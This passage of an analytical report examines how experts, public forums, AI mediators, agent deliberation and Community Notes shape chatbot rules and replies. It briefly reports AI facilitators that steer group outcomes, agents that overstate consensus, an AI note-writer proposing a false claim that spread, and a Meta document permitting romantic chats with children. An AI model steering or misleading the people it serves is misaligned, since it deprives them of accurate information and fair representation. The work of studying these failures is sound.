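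One reply is that the rules will have no effect unless a company is involved. Feng and colleagues also suggest that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association could hold their own sessions, and that non-profits could set the agenda. This would free the experts to raise harms the company had overlooked, but the company would still decide which rules to adopt. It could make that decision easier to judge by publishing the experts' proposals and its reasons for rejecting any. The experts would also need to see how the model behaves and be able to propose revisions. Baum and Laux count rule-writing as control over a working system only if it meets both conditions.

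### Cases that the rules did not foresee

Even a well-chosen group will miss things. In the University of Washington's summary, one of the lawyers gives the example of a person charged with drink-driving who has DACA status, which lets some people who came to the United States as children without papers stay and work. A conviction could lead to deportation, so this status could completely change the plea bargain strategy. According to the summary, it is unrealistic to expect an AI to ask about DACA whenever someone mentions drink-driving. It recommends that the AI warn users that missing facts could change the answer.

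A chatbot could improve on a general warning by following a rule to explain that a criminal conviction can affect immigration status. The rule would cover this case and many others, and users would not have to reveal their status in the chat. Several of the experts worried that a court might later obtain such chats.

When a written rule has a gap, a group can settle it once. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes four rules for mental health chatbots that two trainee clinical psychologists helped to write. One required the chatbot to provide a crisis line or similar resource in certain conversations. A message about self-injury showed that the clinicians had not decided whether "self-harm" included hurting oneself without wanting to die. One of them ruled in writing that it did, but that disordered eating did not count. A reviewer who handled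 such messages one at a time might have decided differently on different days.

OpenAI introduced safety summaries to catch warning signs spread across several chats. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In OpenAI's internal tests of cases where the risk of suicide or self-harm emerged across conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 39 per cent.

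### From a written rule to a reply

Good rules help only if the model follows them. The best evidence that training can achieve this is the large rise in AI-graded compliance after OpenAI's 2025 update. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any change to the model might have raised those scores a little, though it is unlikely to have raised them from 27 to 92 per cent. The AI graders also applied OpenAI's own rules, so a high score means that ChatGPT followed those rules, not that they were good for users.

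AI graders can also misapply rules. Lyu and colleagues gave the clinicians' rules to Llama 3.3, an older open model that PolicyPad's experts had also used to test their drafts. Of 65 replies that contained an emergency or crisis number, the model marked 55 as lacking one. When the researchers asked it only whether a crisis resource was present, it correctly answered yes for 54 of those 55, so it could detect the number but did not use that information when applying the rule.

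Other graders have done better. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of an automated safety test called VERA-MH, found that the AI grader's safety ratings were similar to those of experienced clinicians. Because graders vary, a company needs to check its own against clinicians' judgements before relying on it.

To address this, Lyu and colleagues had the AI answer 16 factual questions about each conversation and its reply, except that a simple text search checked for the crisis number. Ordinary software then applied the clinicians' rules to the answers. This makes every decision traceable to a particular rule and fact, but the AI can still get the facts wrong.

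The engineers' choices mattered more than the clinicians' rules. The researchers tested the system on 500 borderline messages that most automated safety filters had classified as harmless. After a revision that included the ruling on self-injury, the system blocked 80 replies (16 per cent), up from 30 (6 per cent). The new rules accounted for only about six of the 50 additional blocks. The rest came from new wording in the questions to the AI, which more often left it unable to determine whether a user was in acute distress.

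When the AI could not determine a fact, the software assumed the worst. The engineers had chosen this default, and without it the system would have blocked only 24 replies. The researchers showed the two clinicians the drawbacks of this default and offered alternatives, but both chose to keep it. The experts made this decision themselves, but they could do so only because someone had measured the effect of a setting their rules did not mention.

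## Public deliberation on how AI should answer, with AI as mediator

Clinicians and lawyers know which answers are dangerous, but they have no special authority on how human-like a chatbot should be, or how much it should remember about someone who confides in it. Companies have begun to put these questions to the public. In October 2023, Meta had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spend a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave.

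### Meta's weekend forum

The forum was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey people, give them information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, then met by video in small groups of eight to ten people, according to Meta. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had stayed silent and intervening when somebody was uncivil. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in sessions for all participants.

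Opinions can change without a forum, so another 1,108 people answered both surveys but did not attend. The researchers subtracted the change in this control group from the change among participants. One proposal, for example, would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Brazilian participants' average support for it fell by 1.06 points, while support among the Brazilian controls rose by 0.09. The estimated effect of the forum was therefore a fall of about 1.15 points, the largest in the study.

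This table gives the percentage of participants in favour of six proposals, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
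| Train chatbots to offer friendship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Let users interact in any legal way, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

Participants became more opposed to secret use of their past conversations and more supportive of open use with a delete button. Both changes were significantly larger than in the control group in every country except Germany. Some of the new support came from people who previously had no opinion. In the United States, support for open use with a delete button rose by 11 points, while the share of "don't know" answers fell by eight points.

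Participants' views on most proposals changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty showed a significant difference: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. About seven would have been significant by chance if the forum had changed nobody's mind.

Meta's announcement made the weekend sound more persuasive than these results suggest. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. That figure matches the biggest gain on a quiz question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, but the largest movement on any proposal was about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that discussion increased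 agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed, but the share in favour fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

Chang and colleagues consider the results generalisable to each country's population. This is optimistic, because only about a third of the people first surveyed were interested in taking part, and only 39 per cent of those invited turned up. The researchers weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from the rest of the population in other ways. The controls had also expressed interest, which makes the comparison fairer, but 74 per cent of them completed the study, so they may have been a less selective group.

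### Romance, and what Meta did with the answers

After the discussions, about 37 per cent of participants in every country thought informed users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Opposition ranged from 43 per cent in the United States to 51 per cent in Germany. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run the forum, analysed a sample of the conversations and identified Spain and Brazil as the countries where participants felt strongly against such relationships. The people who spoke most forcefully may not have been typical of their country.

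German support rose the most, from 26 to 37 per cent. However, German participants had started 1.1 points below the German controls on the ten-point scale, so part of the rise may be a return towards the average.

The wording mattered too. In Brazil, 78 per cent wanted chatbots to stick to friendship and 64 per cent wanted to let users interact with them in any legal way, so at least 42 per cent must have supported both. An engineer could not follow both instructions for a user who wants a virtual girlfriend, and the percentages don't show which one those people would drop.

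Another proposal, closer to conversations about distress, would let chatbots use conversational tactics to draw out users' deepest thoughts and feelings to support them, as long as users know it is happening. Support was 71 per cent in Brazil and 66 per cent in Spain, but 56 per cent in Germany and the United States. Because nearly a third of Germans were opposed, a company might do better to ask each user than to apply the majority's preference to everyone.

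Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits the forum with influencing notifications that tell users about AI activity, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to give its AI agents a more neutral manner by default. It names no plan that Meta dropped because of the forum, so an outsider can't tell how much of this Meta would have done anyway. Meta has since held a forum with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and taken part in an industry-wide one with 503 people in India and the United States.

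Participants in public forums also do not see the detailed rules that staff apply. In August 2025, a Reuters investigation carried by Global News revealed that an internal Meta document had permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said it had removed such passages after Reuters asked about them. More than 70 per cent of the forum's participants in each country had wanted no chatbot romance, though the forum had asked about users in general, not children.

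### Public votes that reached a model or its rules

Anthropic tested a more direct method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to one another. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI uses during training to judge which of two answers is better.

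About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias, for instance about age and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

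The experiment showed that public input can change a model's behavior, though the change was modest. The researchers selected statements with broad support, which excluded those that divided participants. The excluded statements may be the most important ones for a question like whether a couple should end a pregnancy.

In its 2025 collective alignment work, OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative replies to questions on which values differ and to explain their rankings, then compared their choices with the Spec. People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI clarified some passages and deferred or declined other changes.

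In both projects, people gave their judgements separately. This quickly shows what they already agree on, but someone at the company has to write the compromise on everything else.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a compromise

Google DeepMind built an AI system to do that writing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works with groups of about five:

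1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, with equal weight for each person, and picks the statements to show.
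5. The people rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The models use the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the group votes again.

At the end, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never speak to each other, as in mediation where the mediator meets each side separately.

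Suppose a company asks five members of the public to consider three drafts of what a chatbot should tell a woman like Ana, who has stopped taking her antidepressant because she might be pregnant. In Draft A, the chatbot tells her to stay off the drug for the baby's sake. In Draft B, it tells her that staying off the drug is safest until she sees a doctor, but that the decision is hers. In Draft C, it tells her only that the decision is hers.

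The second model predicts that two people would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and the fifth would rank them B, A, C. The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs, so B wins because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. B would come last if only first choices counted. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes the drafts.

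One group member, who has had depression, objects that B ignores how ill Ana feels. The revised statement adds some sympathy and a crisis line number, and all five accept it.

The group has now agreed on advice that could hurt her. Doctors often recommend that women continue an antidepressant during pregnancy, because untreated depression carries its own risks and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. None of the members knew this, so it appeared in none of their opinions or critiques. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

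An expert could correct the mistake before the vote, as the panels at Meta's forum could. The group might then agree that the chatbot should encourage women in this position to restart their drug. Even if that advice were right for most of them, restarting could be dangerous for Ana if she once had a manic episode while taking the drug. The five people endorsed a statement about a type of question, so their agreement is no evidence about her medical history.

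A group like this is better suited to deciding how firmly the chatbot should urge Ana to call a doctor, or whether it should ask about the pregnancy at all. Clinicians can supply the facts about the drug, and the chatbot or a prescriber has to ask about the rest.

### What 5,734 people made of it

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator, after some training, and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with the AI's statements more after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators were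 not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced mediator.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might just have valued a statement they had worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI used them for only some of the statements. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

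Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous one scores 100. This score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The score did not change in 75 groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But people also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so the change may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

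The statements reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and in a computer analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The final test was an online citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population, discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinions in separate groups often shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

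When many groups move in the same direction, the cause may be a bias in the AI that writes statements for all of them. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the movement of opinion. This result makes a large effect unlikely, but a study of 200 people could miss a small one. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which real citizens' assemblies normally include.

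### Agreement on the wording

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or whether the AI found wording that offended nobody. Some of the trial's figures support the second explanation. In 60 per cent of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed, and in 67 per cent, they chose the group's statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least 27 per cent of rounds, participants chose the group's statement without reporting a change of mind. The AI may have expressed their view better than they had, or left out the part they would have argued about.

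A more basic objection is that deliberation need not aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards agreement. Tessler and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. For a chatbot answering questions about abortion, such an account may be more useful than a compromise, since the chatbot could present both positions.

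A later study used a related but different design. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided by text chat how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators in the live chat did not significantly improve consensus. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. The study also found that the AI could steer the outcome. A company that judged its public consultations by how fair they felt would miss both the AI's influence and the lack of more equal participation.

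### Agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, participants must write, read and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the main remaining constraint. One response is to let people send in their place an AI agent that could take part in far more discussions than they have time for.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried this with 746 Americans in an experiment whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. The task was to divide a budget between four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person went through three processes in random order:

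- **Direct discussion:** the person debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person and then debated on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person, read four invented interviews and decided the budget alone.

People liked direct discussion best and the single AI least. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the two on the main satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent on a fairness questionnaire. The remaining fairness gap was small enough to be due to chance.

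The share recovered depends heavily on the measure, however. This table uses the study's standardised scores:

| Measure | Agents' lead over the single AI | Direct discussion's lead over the single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
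| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

"Direct discussion" also meant talking to four machines, and some people found it hard to keep up. Nobody in the study debated with other humans. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine such a debate, they split evenly between joining it themselves and sending an agent.

Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers ran 5,947 debates between agents that represented invented people. They scored how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group decided on 25 per cent for each, 20 per cent of the money would be allocated differently from how that person wanted, and the score would be 80.

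Agents had more influence when their instructions asked for longer messages, specific numbers or less cooperation, and when they spoke later. Instructions to argue more analytically made no clear difference. Of the five models tested, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

A person who knew this could gain influence by telling their agent to be long-winded and stubborn, or by paying for a better model. If everyone did this, the advantage would shrink, but discussions would get longer and harder to settle. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns, but they have not tested this. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

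Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents drafted rules in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because no agent still objected. The researchers switched to budgets to force a real conflict. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups solving a logic puzzle with groups of AI models imitating them. The AI groups reached consensus more often, and in one version of the puzzle they settled on wrong answers.

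When agents deliberate for people about a rule for sensitive questions, the people's absence may matter more than the loss of disagreement. Participants in the budget study changed their own preferences by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion, and by 13.9 after their agent had debated for them. The difference is small, but most people don't hold firm beliefs about a budget for AI policy. Suppose an agent represents somebody who thinks that pregnant women should avoid all medication, and an obstetrician explains to the group why that is wrong. Whether the agent defends the belief or abandons it, it has to guess how the person would have responded. Unless somebody passes on the explanation, that person will still hold the belief the next time a pregnant friend asks for advice.

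## Crowd ratings of AI-written notes on X

In the Habermas Machine, groups of about five people accept or reject an AI-written statement. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a much larger crowd. Contributors propose short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

Suppose a popular post tells pregnant women to throw away their antidepressants. A contributor might propose a note warning against stopping them suddenly. According to X's developer documentation, a note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source. In principle anyone can join, but newcomers start by rating notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, reports that newcomers can write notes once they have helped five notes reach a verdict. A note's status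 usually becomes final after two weeks.

### How the score rewards agreement across a divide

At first, a simple majority decided which notes appeared. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, X replaced this rule in March 2022 with a *bridging algorithm*, which favours agreement between raters with different points of view. The algorithm is meant to remove the effect of shared politics, which is one reason raters' errors are correlated.

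The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

Here *μ* is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*<sub>u</sub> is the generosity of this rater, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is the helpfulness of this note. The factors *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. Raters do not declare their politics, so the software infers their viewpoints by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that the main divide is between left and right.

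The software then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Only *i*<sub>n</sub> is used as the note's score, so approval that the raters' viewpoints can explain does not raise it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) adds that the model penalises large values of *i* five times as heavily as large values of *f*, so it attributes as much as possible to viewpoint.

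In this invented example, *μ* is 0.3, every rater is equally generous, and raters on the left and right have viewpoints of −1 and +1. Both notes have the approval of eight raters out of ten:

| | Left raters who approve | Right raters who approve | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the right, exactly as they voted. For Note B, it predicts 0.8 for everyone. (The penalties would change the scores only slightly, to 0.20 and 0.49.)

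The basic model displays a note when its score reaches 0.40 and withdraws it if the score later falls below 0.39, so Note B passes and Note A fails. A majority vote would have passed both. The full system now combines several such models and applies further tests. One of the tests that Andreou and Sirivianos list requires the note's viewpoint to be less than 0.5 from neutral, and Note A would fail that test too.

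### AI programs join the writers

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both AI programs and people should write notes, but only people should decide which ones to show. Their ratings could then help train AI to write better notes. X announced the change on 1 July 2025. The Week (2025) reported X's promise that AI notes would appear only if people with different perspectives found them helpful.

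*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from X's Community Notes team, describes the rules for AI writers. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily quota depends on its *hit rate*, the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. Human writers, who face no such quota, average about 1.4 per cent.

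Within a year, AI programs were writing many of the notes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes that the public saw each day. By May 2026, according to the publication Indicator, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 per cent. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent by itself. It uses X's Grok models, including one trained on what contributors had previously found helpful.

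Notes from X's program have to pass the same ratings as any other writer's. But X, which runs the scoring algorithm, now also writes about half of the notes that pass it, although the project began with ordinary users checking posts.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. They consider AI writing an addition to human work, which is mostly right. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52 per cent of displayed notes in September 2026, the number from all other writers had fallen by about 11 per cent over the year (0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89).

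### How AI notes compare with human ones

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that AI notes were twice as likely as human notes to appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite when they ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts:

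| Study | Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute | Share accepted, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| R Street Institute | Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| R Street Institute | Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Li and Bakker | Share displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
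| Li and Bakker | Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

R Street compared all notes, although AI and human writers choose different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, and their quotas penalize bad choices. Many human notes are about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers largely ignore. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer in this respect, but their AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it. People had therefore often written their notes first and collected more ratings, which raises a note's chance of success. When the same people rated every note on a post, the AI's notes did slightly better.

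Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the preference was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI did especially well on health and medicine, where good sources are easy to find.

The AI was worse than human writers at judging whether a post needed a note. On posts that had both kinds of note, raters called the note unnecessary in 37 per cent of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 26 per cent for human notes. The AI often corrected jokes, satire or personal opinions as if they were factual claims.

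### Accuracy and the spread of corrected posts

A high score means that people with different views approve of a note, but they could all be wrong. The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues also cite research showing that reposts fall by 46 per cent once a post has a note, and another study in which the spread of misleading posts fell by 62 per cent. All of this research used notes from before AI writers joined.

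These percentages also overstate the effect on a fast-moving post. If a post gets 80 per cent of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 per cent prevents only about 9 per cent of the total. Fortune (2025) reported research by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas in which the average delay for notes fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’* describes an earlier redesign that allowed some notes to appear within 20 minutes of a post. But R Street's median of about six hours is measured from when the note is written, and excludes the many notes that never reach a verdict.

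AI writers have shortened the time before a note is proposed. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post in June 2026, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. But half of the posts in its largest list were more than three hours old when it received them.

A wrong note can also do harm before contributors have finished rating it. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on the screenshots and later deleted it. The rating system had worked as X intended, but CJR reports that the note still led to public accusations against MSNBC.

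### Contested subjects and health claims

Requiring agreement between opponents means that fewer notes appear on the subjects that divide them most. R Street found that 5.7 per cent of human notes on politics appeared, compared with 15.8 per cent of AI notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by the builder of an AI writer for American elections, warns that raters may not publish a correction even if its wording is accurate and neutral.

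The algorithm can also miss differences between raters that matter for health claims. Two people on the left may disagree about whether to trust public health agencies. If both approve a note about vaccines, they have agreed despite the difference that matters most for that post, but the algorithm treats them as having the same viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved its predictions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most.

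Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show them. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, are wary of adding scales, because most people rate very few notes and the extra scale may pick up random variation. Andreou and Sirivianos tested their scale on ratings that the model had not seen, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for it. But a second scale would not necessarily get more vaccine notes published. If X required agreement on both scales, people who distrust health agencies could block notes that now pass.

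Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 per cent of the notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared, and that this happened more often on posts about health or politics. Once a note was visible, people tended to rate it up if they shared its writer's views and down if they opposed them.

### Overloaded raters and organised votes

X can add AI writers far more easily than it can add volunteers to rate their notes. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and in June 2026 more than half of undecided notes had fewer than ten. In R Street's data, 72 per cent of AI notes and 80 per cent of human notes were undecided, although some of these had plenty of ratings from only one side. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes that they marked as unnecessary.

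The Community Writer is designed to limit this waste. It drops drafts that are unlikely to succeed and can delete a note after as few as three bad ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52 per cent of the displayed notes while using 22 per cent of all ratings, which is almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as other writers produced. AI drafts therefore need not overwhelm the raters if their makers are selective. They may still discourage human volunteers, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) suggests that people whose notes rarely appear may stop writing.

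X is also testing Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note on request and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. This lets raters suggest changes to a note as well as accept or reject it, but Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that the drafts come from Grok, which has spread false information about past events.

Groups can also organise to vote notes down. In one case described by CJR, a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost that status. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

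Bridging is a weak defence against accounts with little rating history, because the model treats a new rater as politically neutral. If two such accounts rated Note B as unhelpful, its approval would fall from 8 of 10 to 8 of 12, and its score from 0.5 to about 0.37, low enough for X to withdraw it. A real attack would need more people, because popular posts get many more ratings and X filters out some unreliable raters.

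Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings track the quality of notes after allowing for politics. On busy notes, their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated attacks changed the scores less. But the method measures quality by the raters' own consensus, so it could reduce the influence of a well-informed minority on a subject that most raters misunderstand.

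### From a public post to a private question

Community Notes can collect hundreds of ratings because the post and the note are public, but Ana's question about her antidepressant is private. Getting even the minimum of ten ratings would mean showing it to ten strangers who, like the members of a panel, could not account for facts she had left out.

Disagreement among raters also has different consequences, since a post on X stays as it was if they cannot agree on a note, but Ana gets no advice if they cannot agree on an answer. A bridging rule could even hold back sound advice because some raters distrust doctors, when all that matters to her is whether the advice is safe.

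The method suits general explanations better. A health service could publish a short text on stopping antidepressants during pregnancy, have clinicians check the facts, and ask a varied crowd whether the text is clear and fair. A chatbot could then use it without showing anyone's message to the crowd. For a rule about abortion, a bridging score could also identify wording that both sides accept, which a majority vote cannot do.

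Hospitals that use AI to draft replies could use the same kind of quota without a crowd. The New York system drafted replies even to messages that staff never answered. If the number of drafts depended on how often clinicians found them useful, staff would have less to read. But the hospital would have to check accepted drafts for errors, because otherwise the quota would also rise when tired doctors approved flawed replies.

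## What human review costs in privacy

Volunteers who rate notes on X read public posts, but people who confide in ChatGPT probably assume that nobody else is reading. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies.

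### What the contractors on Project Lily see

According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, contractors summarise what a user wanted, then score several versions of ChatGPT's reply from one to seven. They mark replies down for flattery, emojis and stilted language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. The ratings are meant to improve later replies, so a user who received dangerous advice gives up some privacy without getting a correction.

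Contractors can see whole conversations but not usernames. They also see a "user memories summary" above the conversation, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A contractor rating a question about a rash might therefore learn about something the user discussed months earlier. OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, software that masks names, addresses and other identifiers, but admits that sensitive details can get through. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

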